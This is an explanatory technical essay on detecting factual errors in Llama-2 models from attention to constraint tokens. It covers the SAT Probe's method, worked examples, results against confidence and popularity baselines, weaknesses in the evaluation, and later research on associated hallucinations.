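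The film prompt contains a question about whether any movie meets two constraints, a director and an award, followed by the start of a reply, "Yes, the name of the movie is". When the director was Spielberg, Llama-2 13B completed the reply with *Schindler's List*, which met both constraints. When the director was Pendragon, it gave *The Lost Thing* in one case and *The Last of the Mohicans* in another. Neither was Pendragon's film, but one of them had won the award. Separate verifiers for each constraint can distinguish these two errors, which a single right-or-wrong label would treat alike.

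The verifiers are simple programs. For questions with one correct answer, the model's first tokens must match it exactly, so the prompts lead straight to the answer, as in "The player was born in". For questions that ask for a word with certain letters, such as one that starts with "e" and ends with "t", the program checks the first and last letters. For questions about books and Nobel laureates, it looks up the answer in Wikidata, and GPT-3.5 then judges whether, for example, the required author is on the list of the book's authors. If the model is asked for a Hemingway book published between 1923 and 1939 and names *The Old Man and the Sea*, which came out in 1952, only the date constraint fails. If the lookup doesn't find the title, both constraints fail, even though the search may have missed a real book.

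The framework also gives a measure of difficulty that does not depend on how well known an entity is. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call a question more constrained if fewer answers satisfy it, and they used a list of English words to count the answers to the word questions. Accuracy fell from 31 per cent on the least constrained fifth of these questions to 10 per cent on the most constrained fifth for the 7B model, and from 42 to 12 per cent for the 70B model. The 70B model was therefore hardly better than the 7B model on the most constrained questions.

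The researchers consider only questions in which every constraint must hold, not those in which meeting one of several is enough. They also assume they know which tokens express each constraint. This is easy in their datasets, where a template puts the name in a fixed place, but applying the method to ordinary text would first require finding those tokens.

### Measuring attention to a constraint

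The simplest measure is the attention weight from the last token $T$ to a constraint token $c$. A name usually has several tokens, so the researchers take the largest weight for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$:

$$A_{T,C}^{\ell,h} = \max_{c \in C} A_{T,c}^{\ell,h}$$

Experiments on correct answers suggested reading only the last subject token. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that this works for most names but not all. For the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., for example, Llama-2 7B attends very little to "Jr" and most to "Oubre", which it splits into "O" and "ubre".

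Suppose a head gives weights of 0.03 to "Kelly", 0.05 to "O", 0.30 to "ubre" and 0.02 to "Jr". Looking only at the last token would make it seem that the head almost ignores the name. The average weight is 0.10 and the maximum is 0.30. The maximum also loses information, because it would be only 0.10 if the head spread the same total of 0.40 evenly over the four tokens. A name with many tokens also has more chances of getting one high weight.

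The other measure is the length, or norm, of the attention contribution, which also reflects the size of the vectors that the heads copy. The researchers add the contributions of a layer's heads, take the norm, and again keep the maximum over the constraint's tokens. Adding this over all layers gives the total attention to the constraint:

$$\sum_{\ell} \max_{c \in C} \big\lVert a_{T,c}^{\ell} \big\rVert, \qquad a_{T,c}^{\ell} = \sum_{h} a_{T,c}^{\ell,h}$$

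Contributions from different heads can partly cancel in this sum. If one head contributes (3, 0) and another (−2, 1), the vectors have lengths of 3 and about 2.2, but their sum, (1, 1), has a length of about 1.4.

Both measures depend only on the prompt, so they are available before the model starts to answer. But they can't distinguish between different answers to the same prompt. If a model sampled "1963" on one attempt and "1980" on the next, both answers would have the same attention values. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoided this problem by always taking the most probable token, so each prompt has one answer.

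### More attention, more correct answers

Before training a detector, the researchers checked whether attention varies with accuracy at all. They asked the models for the birth years of 13,631 basketball players and sorted the questions by total attention to the player's name. Accuracy in each fifth was as follows:

| Total attention to the name | Llama-2 13B: correct (%) | Llama-2 70B: correct (%) |
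|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 6 | 31 |
| Second fifth | 7 | 48 |
| Third fifth | 9 | 73 |
| Fourth fifth | 23 | 88 |
| Strongest fifth | 65 | 91 |

As expected, accuracy rises with attention to the constraint in both models. For the 13B model, accuracy differs by only three percentage points across the three fifths of questions with the weakest attention, so attention mainly identifies the questions that the model is likely to get right. For the 70B model, accuracy climbs steadily and then levels off. Flagging the fifth with the weakest attention would catch 41 per cent of the 70B model's errors and 24 per cent of the 13B model's, compared with 20 per cent for a random fifth. Of the flagged answers from the 70B model, 31 per cent would be correct.

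Attention also varies with the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its answer. The 70B model attended strongly to the name in its 25 most confident answers, which were all correct, and weakly in its 25 least confident answers, which were all wrong. The 13B model showed the same contrast, except that one of its 25 least confident answers was correct. These answers are the extremes of a large dataset, so they show that the pattern exists but not how often it holds. The fifths in the table are better evidence because they cover every question.

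The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared models of different sizes on the same players. When both models attended strongly to a name, both usually answered correctly, and when both attended weakly, both usually failed. Where only the larger model succeeded, it tended to attend more strongly than the smaller one, relative to each model's own maximum attention. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that larger models attend more in absolute terms. The plot shows only the most common outcome for each combination of attention values, which hides the exceptions.

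### Popularity

Attention might be strong for some players simply because they are famous. To measure popularity, Yuksekgonul and colleagues counted the site links on a player's Wikidata page, which roughly reflects how many language editions of Wikipedia cover the player. Gur Shelef has fewer than ten, and Michael Jordan has more than 90. Accuracy on birth years rises steeply with this count:

| Site links | Llama-2 7B: correct (%) | Llama-2 13B: correct (%) | Llama-2 70B: correct (%) |
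|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 11 | 12 | 52 |
| 11 to 20 | 27 | 38 | 81 |
| 21 to 30 | 64 | 80 | 96 |
| 31 to 40 | 79 | 92 | 99 |
| More than 40 | 90 | 97 | 98 |

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) had studied popularity a year earlier, over a wider range of facts. They built PopQA, which has about 14,000 questions on 16 relations, and measured a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every relation, and the correlation was stronger in larger models. It was about 0.4 for the largest GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, presumably because the small model often failed on popular subjects too.

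Mallen and colleagues found that larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo with 6 billion parameters answered 15 per cent correctly, the 20-billion version 16 per cent and the largest GPT-3 model 19 per cent. In the basketball data, however, the 70B model did far better than the 13B model on the least popular players. The results need not conflict, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had dropped players with fewer than five site links to avoid extremely obscure ones. Mallen and colleagues expected that scaling would not extend reliable memorisation far into the long tail of obscure subjects. The results of Calderon and colleagues suggest that newer models store more rare facts than that forecast implied, though they still recall them less reliably than popular ones.

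The effect of popularity also depends on the relation. For questions about countries, Mallen and colleagues found high accuracy and no clear trend with popularity. Models can guess a country from the form of a name or fall back on the most common answer, just as they answer "red" when asked about colours. Accuracy rose clearly with popularity for questions about directors, where guessing rarely works. A detector based on popularity would therefore wrongly flag many correct answers about the countries of obscure subjects.

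Popularity is still useful in practice. Mallen and colleagues built a system that looks up a Wikipedia passage only when the subject's popularity falls below a threshold. It improved performance on PopQA by up to 10 per cent and halved the cost of using GPT-3. Large models did worse on some popular subjects when they were always given a passage, because it could mislead them.

Attention carries some of the same information. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, to predict a player's popularity from the attention weights on the player's name. On players not seen in training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual popularity was 0.66 for the 7B model, 0.65 for 13B and 0.67 for 70B, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

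The result covers only 4,022 players with at least 15 site links, about 30 per cent of the dataset. The researchers left out players with fewer links because they found less meaningful signal there. Attention therefore separated well-known players from very famous ones, but the test did not include the most obscure players, about whom models make most of their errors.

These correlations may mean that attention tracks whether the model can recall the birth year, with popularity as one cause of that. Or attention may track only fame, in which case a page-view count would predict errors just as well. The researchers' later tests favour the first reading, since their attention detector generally predicted errors better than popularity did. Unlike popularity, attention can also differ between two questions about the same person, which in principle gives it an advantage.

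### How the SAT Probe works

The SAT Probe (short for "constraint satisfaction probe") is a linear classifier that takes these attention weights as input. Yuksekgonul and colleagues build it in the following steps:

1. Run the model on a set of questions, record its answers, and use the verifiers to mark each constraint as satisfied or not.
2. For each question, take the largest attention weight from the last token to the constraint's tokens, separately for every head in every layer. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so this gives 1,024 numbers. The 13B model gives 1,600 and the 70B model 5,120.
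3. Standardise each number by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from these numbers whether the answer satisfies the constraint.

For a new question, the probe estimates the probability that the answer satisfies constraint $k$ as

$$\hat{P}(V_k = 1) = \sigma(w \cdot z_k + b)$$

where $z_k$ holds the standardised attention weights, $w$ the learned weights and $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The true answer is necessary only for the training questions. The attention weights cost nothing extra, because the model computes them anyway.

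The logistic regression has to be kept simple, since there can be more inputs than examples. The dataset of mother tongues has only 919 questions. If half of them went into training, the probe for the 70B model would have to learn 5,120 weights from about 460 examples, and it could fit these perfectly by chance. The researchers therefore use L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the usual formulation, training minimises

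$$\lVert w \rVert_1 + C \sum_{n} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_n (w \cdot z_n + b)}\big)$$

where $y_n$ is 1 if answer $n$ satisfied the constraint and −1 if it did not. The setting $C$ controls how much the fit to the data counts against the penalty. It was 0.05 here, which is a strong penalty, and the L1 form of the penalty makes many learned weights exactly zero. The researchers repeated the procedure with ten random splits into training and test data and averaged the results.

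The SAT Probe's learned weights can be negative. If strong attention from some head tends to accompany errors, the probe will learn a negative weight for that head. A successful SAT Probe therefore shows that the pattern of attention predicts errors, but not that more attention always means a better answer.

An invented example with two heads shows the calculation. Suppose the question asks for a film directed by Anna Velden that won the Golden Lantern. For the director, head 1 gives weights of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.05 to the three tokens of the name, so its value is the largest of these, 0.08. The other values are calculated the same way. To keep the example short, both constraints use the same means and learned weights, although the researchers trained a separate probe for each constraint when they tested constraints individually.

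| | Velden, head 1 | Velden, head 2 | Lantern, head 1 | Lantern, head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest attention weight | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Mean in training data | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Standardised value | −1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Learned weight | 1.2 | −0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Standardised value × learned weight | −1.44 | −0.72 | 1.80 | 0.24 |

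With a constant of 0.3, the sum for the director is −1.44 − 0.72 + 0.3 = −1.86, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.13. For the award, the sum is 1.80 + 0.24 + 0.3 = 2.34, and the probability is 0.91. The probe predicts that the film won the award but that Velden did not direct it. The researchers multiply the two probabilities to estimate the probability that the whole answer is correct, which is 0.13 × 0.91, or about 0.12.

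A version of the SAT Probe that uses the norms of the attention contributions instead of the attention weights gave similar results. The weights, which are simpler to collect, therefore seem to contain most of the useful information on their own.

### When multiplying is justified

The probability that both constraints hold is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Multiplying two separate estimates ignores this dependence. The product is correct if, once the attention weights are known, satisfying one constraint makes the other no more or less likely. Multiplying also assumes that attention to the award carries no information about whether the director is right, because each probe uses only the attention to its own constraint.

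For the word questions, assuming that the two constraints are independent can cause only a small error on average. Llama-2 7B got the first letter right 93 per cent of the time and the last letter right 23 per cent of the time. It must therefore have got both right between 16 and 23 per cent of the time, however the two are related, and multiplying the two rates gives 21 per cent.

Assuming independence is less safe for the book questions. The same model named a book by the right author 38 per cent of the time and one from the right period 11 per cent of the time, which would give 4 per cent for both if these were independent. But about 9 per cent satisfied both in a sample of answers that the researchers used as a baseline. One likely reason is that the verifier marks both constraints as failed whenever Wikidata has no matching book. A real book can satisfy either one, so the two tend to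 fail together. The attention weights could account for some of this dependence, but only if the probe for each constraint can detect from its own tokens that the model is about to invent a title.

The paper's overall success rates don't show how strong the dependence is. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the rate for satisfying both constraints is higher than the rate for one of them alone, which is impossible if the rates refer to the same answers. For example, the 7B model reportedly satisfied both constraints in 12 per cent of the Nobel questions but got the birthplace right in only 6 per cent.

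Dependence between constraints matters less if a user only wants to rank answers by reliability, but it can still change the ranking. Suppose the estimated probabilities of satisfying two constraints are 0.9 and 0.3 for one answer and 0.5 and 0.5 for another. Multiplying each pair gives 0.27 and 0.25, so the first answer ranks higher. If the two constraints were as closely linked as possible, the probability of satisfying both would be the smaller estimate, and the second answer would rank higher, with 0.5 against 0.3. A single probe that uses the attention to both constraints to predict whether the whole answer is correct would avoid assuming independence, but it would not show which constraint failed.

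### What weak attention might mean

Weak attention to a name may mean that the model does not recognise it. This fits the link between attention and popularity, and the experiments by Ferrando and colleagues, in which steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced attention to the name in two of three models. But those experiments concern a few heads, while the SAT Probe uses attention from all of them.

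The model may also have learned the name but not the attribute. If a head's query matches vectors that encode something like a birth year, and the early layers have not added one to the name's vector, the match may be poor and the weight low. But a head could also respond to any person's name, regardless of which facts the model has learned about that person. It would then attend strongly to the name and copy nothing useful from it.

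Fine-tuning experiments add some evidence that attention to names and hallucination change together. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) trained models on biographies that contained new facts. It measured attention to the person's name at the point where the model begins to state a fact about that person, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28, where this attention peaks, and compared it with the attention in a model trained only on facts it already knew. The paper links changes in this attention to how much the model hallucinates, and proposes adding a few known facts late in training to restore the attention and reduce the errors. This extra training could affect much else in the network, so fewer errors after it would not prove that weaker attention causes them.

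Finally, the model may rely on the wording of the question, which the researchers' templates keep constant. A model that depends on the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues described can produce a plausible answer with little attention to the subject. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) reports something similar in very small models during training. In one experiment, a model had to learn facts about 16 subjects and four relations, with eight possible answers to each relation. It first guessed among all the answers, then for a while among the eight that fit the relation, and only later learned to use the subject. A small model with a single attention head also went through an intermediate stage, which the paper calls "hallucination", in which its answers always fit the relation but often not the subject.

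The SAT Probe gives one probability and does not separate these causes, though asking the model further questions could help. If the name is unfamiliar to the model, attention to it should be weak for every relation. If the model lacks one attribute, attention to the name should be weak only for that relation. If the model relies on the wording, it should give similar answers when a researcher swaps in other names. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not run such tests, and their datasets mostly contain one question about each subject.

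Weak attention can also accompany correct recall, because the last token does not have to read the name directly. In the prompts about basketball players, the name comes well before the end, and the reply begins with "The player was born in". Earlier layers could move information about Michael Jordan to the second "player", and the last token could read it there. Attention from the last token to "Jordan" would be weak even though the model used what it knew about him. This indirect route and lucky guesses may explain some of the correct answers in the fifth with the weakest attention.

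## How well attention predicts factual errors

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the SAT Probe on ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts in total. Seven datasets have one constraint per question and cover basketball players' birth years, football teams' founding years, films' directors, songs' performers, people's mother tongues and citizenship, and organisations' headquarters. The other three, about books, Nobel laureates and words, have two constraints per question. All the results come from the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2, a 2023 model family that newer ones have since replaced.

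The researchers compared the probe with three baselines: the model's confidence in its answer, the subject's popularity (only for players, teams, films and songs), and a constant prediction for every answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

### Attention against confidence

The table gives the AUROC of the SAT Probe ("attention") and of confidence for the questions with one constraint:

| Question | 7B: attention | 7B: confidence | 70B: attention | 70B: confidence |
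|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's birth year | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Team's founding year | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Film's director | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Song's performer | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Citizenship | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Headquarters | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call attention and confidence comparable, and over all 21 combinations of model and dataset, their mean AUROCs are 0.81 and 0.80. But attention scores higher only on two relations, mother tongue and citizenship, where it does so in all three models. Confidence scores higher in 14 of the other 15 combinations, and the two tie on headquarters for the 70B model. For birth years, confidence improves from 0.82 to 0.91 between the smallest and the largest model, while attention stays at 0.81.

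Attention predicted errors better than popularity did in all 12 comparisons. In the 70B model, the margin was 0.18 for films but only 0.01 for founding years. So attention seems to carry some information about errors beyond the subject's fame, at least as measured by site links.

The researchers also report error rates for the fifth of answers that each method ranks as most reliable and the fifth it ranks as least reliable. The 70B model got 34 per cent of the birth years wrong overall. In the most reliable fifth, the error rate was 1 per cent for confidence, 6 per cent for attention and 7 per cent for popularity. In the least reliable fifth, it was 88 per cent for confidence, 73 per cent for attention and 59 per cent for popularity.

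A similar AUROC can be much less useful when the model is mostly wrong or mostly right. The 7B model got 82 per cent of the birth years wrong, and even in the fifth that attention ranked as most reliable, 47 per cent were wrong. For films, the 70B model was wrong only 14 per cent of the time. In the fifth that either method ranked as least reliable, only 34 per cent of the answers were wrong, so about two out of three warnings about those answers would have been false.

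### Combining the two signals

The researchers also tested adding confidence as an input to the probe's logistic regression. This can help if confidence and attention are wrong about different answers. Suppose two correct answers have confidence and attention scores of (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), and two wrong ones have (0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7). On either signal alone, the correct answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, an AUROC of 0.75. Adding the two scores gives both correct answers 1.4 and both wrong ones 0.8, which raises the AUROC to 1.0.

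The model's confidence and its attention to the subject's name can disagree. For players and teams, the model was sometimes confident but wrong while attending very little to the name, and in other cases one signal wrongly indicated an error while the other did not. The two signals disagreed more in larger models.

To two decimal places, the combined detector beat both single signals in nine of the 21 combinations, matched the better one in nine and did worse in three. For headquarters in the 7B model, it reached an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.75 for attention and 0.77 for confidence. For films in the 70B model, it reached 0.80, against 0.73 and 0.75. But for citizenship in the 70B model, adding confidence lowered the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.70. The regression could have given an unhelpful input a weight of zero, so it may have weighted confidence wrongly because the training set was small. The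 researchers do not explain the drop.

### Questions with two constraints

For questions with two constraints, the attention scores below come from multiplying the probe's two estimates.

| Question | 7B: attention | 7B: confidence | 7B: combined | 70B: attention | 70B: confidence | 70B: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Nobel winners | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
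| Words | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Attention does relatively better here. It beats confidence in six of nine combinations when the 13B model is included, and the combined detector beats both in seven. This may be because some of these questions have many correct answers. If ten words start and end with the required letters and the model gives each a probability of 0.08, its confidence in any one of them is low even though all ten are correct.

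The probe can also predict which constraint the answer fails to satisfy:

| Constraint | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Book has the right author | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Book is from the right period | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Person won a Nobel Prize | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Person was born in the right city | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Word has the right first letter | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Word has the right last letter | 0.62 | 0.75 |

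Confidence is a single number for the whole answer, so a low value does not show whether the author or the date is wrong. One could still test how well confidence predicts errors on each constraint, but the researchers compare attention's per-constraint scores only with the constant baseline. We therefore don't know how well confidence would have done on authors, where attention scored 0.84.

Some of the scores may also have simpler explanations. The researchers made sure that no pair of letters appeared in both the training and test data, but individual letters did. If the model usually fails to find words that start with "x", and some heads respond in a recognisable way to "x", the probe could learn to flag that letter and predict errors without detecting whether the model had taken the constraint into account. For the Nobel questions, the words about the prize are the same in every prompt,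 so any difference in attention to them must come from the rest of the prompt, such as the name of the city or the order of the constraints.

### Stopping before the last layer

The model computes its attention weights layer by layer, so a probe can predict an error before the model has finished. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained versions of the SAT Probe that read the weights only up to a chosen layer. For most datasets with one constraint, the probe lost little or no accuracy on the 7B and 13B models when it used only about half of the computation. A system could stop there whenever the probe predicts an error, saving about half the time spent on those questions, and then decline to answer or pass the question to a larger model. Stopping early slightly reduced the probe's accuracy on the 70B model, whose later layers contributed more to the prediction.

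Stopping more questions early saves more computation, but it also loses any correct answers the model would have given to them. Stopping the least reliable fifth of questions halfway through would save 10 per cent of the total computation. If the early probe ranks questions as well as the full one does, only 5 per cent of the stopped questions would have had correct answers for the 7B model's birth years, compared with 66 per cent for the 70B model's films.

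Jiang and colleagues found that, in the chat version of Llama-2 7B, the probability of a correct answer rises steeply only around layer 20 of 32. A probe that does as well with about the first 16 layers as with all 32 probably doesn't depend on that rise. It may detect something earlier, such as how familiar the subject's name is, although attention weights in the early layers could also reflect the relation.

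### One probe for several relations

A separate probe for each relation is awkward because a developer would need to know the relation and have labelled examples of it. The researchers therefore trained one probe on half of each of the seven single-constraint datasets, mixed together, and tested it on the other halves.

The researchers describe the changes in performance as minor, which is fair for the 7B model, where the AUROC fell by about 0.01 on average. The average fall was 0.03 for the 13B model and 0.06 for the 70B model. In the 70B model, the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 for songs, from 0.74 to 0.66 for headquarters and from 0.81 to 0.76 for birth years. The researchers also conclude that the shared probe remains better than popularity, which holds in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception is founding years in the 70B model, where the shared probe scored 0.71 and popularity 0.76.

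All seven relations appeared in both the training and the test data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the probe would work on a new relation, such as the founder of a company. A stricter test would train the probe on six relations, test it on the seventh, and repeat this for each relation. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses this design for types of error, training a probe on four types and testing it on the fifth.

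If the SAT Probe still worked on an unseen relation, that would be evidence that weak attention to the subject is a general sign of failed recall, and developers could use one probe for unlabelled questions. If its AUROC fell to about 0.5, the probe would have learned which heads matter for each relation it had seen, and every new type of question would need new labels. The test should also vary the prompt format, because the questions about players, teams, films and songs are all short exchanges between a user and an assistant, while the other three relations use plain sentences for the model to complete.

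### Weak points in the evaluation

The comparison with confidence is uneven because the SAT Probe is trained on questions with known answers and can use any of 1,024 to 5,120 attention weights, while confidence is one number that requires no labels. Training a logistic regression on confidence alone would not make the comparison fairer, since it would leave the answers in the same order or exactly reverse it. A better comparison would be with another trained probe, such as one that uses the model's hidden state or the probabilities of several possible answers. Without it, the results do not show whether attention to the constraint predicts errors better than other internal values.

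The wording of a prompt can also make confidence a worse predictor of errors. One citizenship prompt reads "Mahmoud Fawzi has a citizenship from", an odd phrase that a model could continue with "Egypt", "the" or "Cairo". A low probability for its first choice may then be due to the phrasing as much as to uncertainty about the country. This could explain why confidence scored only 0.51 on citizenship in the 7B model, barely above chance, but the researchers did not investigate it.

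Some labels are probably wrong too, because answers to questions with one constraint must match the stored answer exactly. If the stored answer is "United Kingdom" and the model writes "the United Kingdom", that counts as an error. The researchers acknowledge that this could add noise, and they chose relations and prompts they expected it to affect least.

Random mistakes in the labels would lower detectors' scores. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are true, but the labelling rule marks 50 of them false. A detector that perfectly separates true answers from false ones would then have an AUROC of about 0.95 instead of 1.0. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse, because a trained probe can learn the pattern. If the rule tends to reject countries whose names take an article, a probe that recognises people from those countries will seem to predict factual errors.

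The datasets for mother tongue, citizenship and headquarters each have fewer than 1,000 prompts, so the probe may overfit. But overfitting would probably lower its score on test questions, so it doesn't explain the high scores. The more serious problem is that the scores are less precise than the reported standard errors of about 0.01 suggest. Those standard errors come from ten random splits of the same questions, so they don't measure how much the AUROC would change with several hundred new names.

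Correct answers to the Nobel questions are also scarce. About 95 per cent of the 7B model's answers in the test data were wrong, which suggests only about 65 correct ones among all 1,290 prompts. Each question appears twice, once with its constraints in each order, so there are even fewer independent cases.

Another possible problem is that the SAT Probe uses the largest weight in a name, which favours long names. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report no control for the number of tokens, so some of the probe's score could come from the length of names. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) includes the number of tokens as a separate variable when it compares attention in correct and wrong answers from ten newer models.

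The near-perfect score for mother tongues is the most suspect. The 70B model got 66 per cent of the birth years right and the 7B model only 18 per cent, but their accuracy on mother tongues was almost the same, at 46 and 48 per cent. If missing knowledge caused most of the errors about mother tongues, the larger model should have made fewer of them. Something else, such as the mix of languages in the dataset or the form of the model's answers, may decide which answers count as correct.

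Suppose half of the people in the dataset speak French, and the model names the right language for them but usually fails for everyone else. A probe that only distinguished French names from other names would have an AUROC close to 1.0. The SAT Probe might do this even though its input doesn't explicitly include the language, since attention heads can respond differently to different names. Researchers could check by training a classifier on the names alone, or by calculating the AUROC separately for the speakers of each language, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues report neither test.

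### Errors despite attention to the constraint

Even if the scores are sound, they miss many errors. The researchers acknowledge that "attention alone does not explain all failures", and they found that the model sometimes attended to the constraint and still answered incorrectly.

Newer evidence suggests that a model can depend on part of a question almost as much when it is wrong as when it is right. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) used questions that describe a scientist and offer two candidate answers. They replaced the vectors of one phrase, such as the name of an award, with an average vector and measured how far the model's preference between the candidates shifted. The average shift was 0.453 for 454 wrong answers and 0.500 for 612 correct ones.

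Tong and colleagues found that wrong answers depended less on the phrase than right answers did for all five kinds of attribute they tested, which is in the same direction as the SAT Probe's results. The difference was large for occupations (0.104 for wrong answers against 0.215 for right ones) but tiny for awards (0.427 against 0.438). Because they measured a phrase's effect on the answer rather than the attention weights, the result doesn't show how well the SAT Probe would do on these questions. It does show why the strength of a model's dependence on the question may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

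### Tests on newer models

The closest later tests use other detectors, so they can't directly confirm or overturn the SAT Probe's scores. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detection, includes perplexity, a measure similar to confidence that is low when the model gave its own text a high probability. On question answering, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for Llama 3.2 3B. In the science category, it had 0.64 and 0.51. Confidence therefore still helps detect errors in newer models, but how much depends on the model and the task. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), seven attention-based detectors scored between 0.67 and 0.84 on trivia questions with Llama 3.2 3B. The questions also differ too much to compare these scores with the SAT Probe's.

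Cheang and colleagues used 12,293 simple factual prompts with Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, which is closer to the original setting. They found that detectors of this general kind perform very differently depending on whether a wrong answer draws on the model's associations with the subject. Overall AUROCs, such as those for Llama-2, therefore depend partly on the mix of errors in the test data.

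## Wrong answers produced by working recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) raised the main objection to detectors such as the SAT Probe in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*. They argue that these detectors pick up whether a model is using what it has learned about a subject, and that a model can give a false answer even when it is.

During training, a model learns to predict the next word, so it learns which names and words occur together, whatever the reason. Texts about Barack Obama often mention Chicago, where he began his political career. The association is strong and mostly useful, but "Chicago" is a wrong completion of "Barack Obama was born in the city of", because he was born in Honolulu.

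Suppose the early layers add "Chicago" to the vector at "Obama" (enrichment), and attention in later layers carries it to the last token (extraction). Both steps work as they would for a true answer, but the model has picked the wrong attribute. A detector that measures how much information came from the subject will find plenty and miss the error. If the model instead has no stored facts about a person and writes "Tokyo", little information comes from the subject, and the same detector can flag the answer.

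Some internal signal might still separate "Chicago" from "Honolulu", because two answers can come from the same steps and leave different traces, for example if different attention heads carry them. Cheang and colleagues therefore tested how similar the traces are. The title of their first version is more absolute than the results. Their 2026 revision has a question as its title, and its subtitle claims only that internal states "mainly" reflect recall.

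### Measuring how much an answer depends on the subject

The researchers took facts about people from Wikidata and asked Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, with prompts such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". They chose these relations because each has one clear answer that is hard to guess. They did not include birthplaces, so the Obama example illustrates the argument but does not come from their data.

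To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the last token's attention to the subject and measured how far the model's output shifted. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions by way of their average:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log_2 \frac{P(w)}{M(w)}$$

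$P$ is the probability distribution over possible next tokens $w$ in the ordinary run, and $Q$ is the distribution after the block. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common.

Suppose a model gives Chicago a probability of 0.7, Honolulu 0.2 and London 0.1. Once the block stops it from using the name, it gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The average distribution is 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45, the two KL terms are 0.43 and 0.41, and the divergence is 0.42. For a person the model has no information about, the block might only change London, Paris and Rome from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, a divergence of about 0.002.

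Cheang and colleagues used the average shift for correct answers as the threshold. A wrong answer that shifts more than this is an associated hallucination, and any other wrong answer is an unassociated one. If the average for correct answers were 0.30, "Chicago" would count as associated and the guess about the unknown person as unassociated. The full counts were:

| | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
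| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Associated share of errors (%) | 16 | 14 |

Both models got more than 70 per cent of the questions wrong, and most of those errors depended only weakly on the subject.

### Inside the network

Associated hallucinations resembled correct answers at each of the three places where, according to the recall account, the subject should affect the output. Corrupting the early MLPs at the subject's tokens, blocking middle-layer attention from the last token to the subject, or corrupting the last token's vector in later layers strongly changed the output for both kinds of answer. The same interventions had less effect on unassociated hallucinations.

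The subject's vectors already differ in the early layers. Their average length in associated hallucinations was about 99 per cent of the length in correct answers. In unassociated ones it was about 96 per cent at the first layer, and the gap widened towards the middle of the network. To find out why, the researchers looked at the second matrix of each MLP, which turns the layer's internal values into its output. The matrix amplifies some directions much more than others. For the input vector $x$ and a matrix $V$ whose columns are the most amplified directions, they computed

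$$r(x) = \frac{\lVert x^{\top} V V^{\top} \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

The ratio $r$ is the share of the squared length of $x$ that lies along the directions the matrix mainly amplifies. If $x$ is (3, 4) and the matrix mainly amplifies the first coordinate, $r$ is 9/25, or 0.36. In both models, $r$ was clearly lower for unassociated hallucinations than for correct answers and associated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues infer that training taught the models about the subjects of correct answers and associated hallucinations, but not enough about the subjects of unassociated hallucinations.

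In the middle layers, the attention contributions from the subject to the last token were about as large in associated hallucinations as in correct answers, and consistently smaller in unassociated hallucinations. This finding bears most directly on the SAT Probe, because it means strong attention to the subject can accompany a false answer as easily as a true one.

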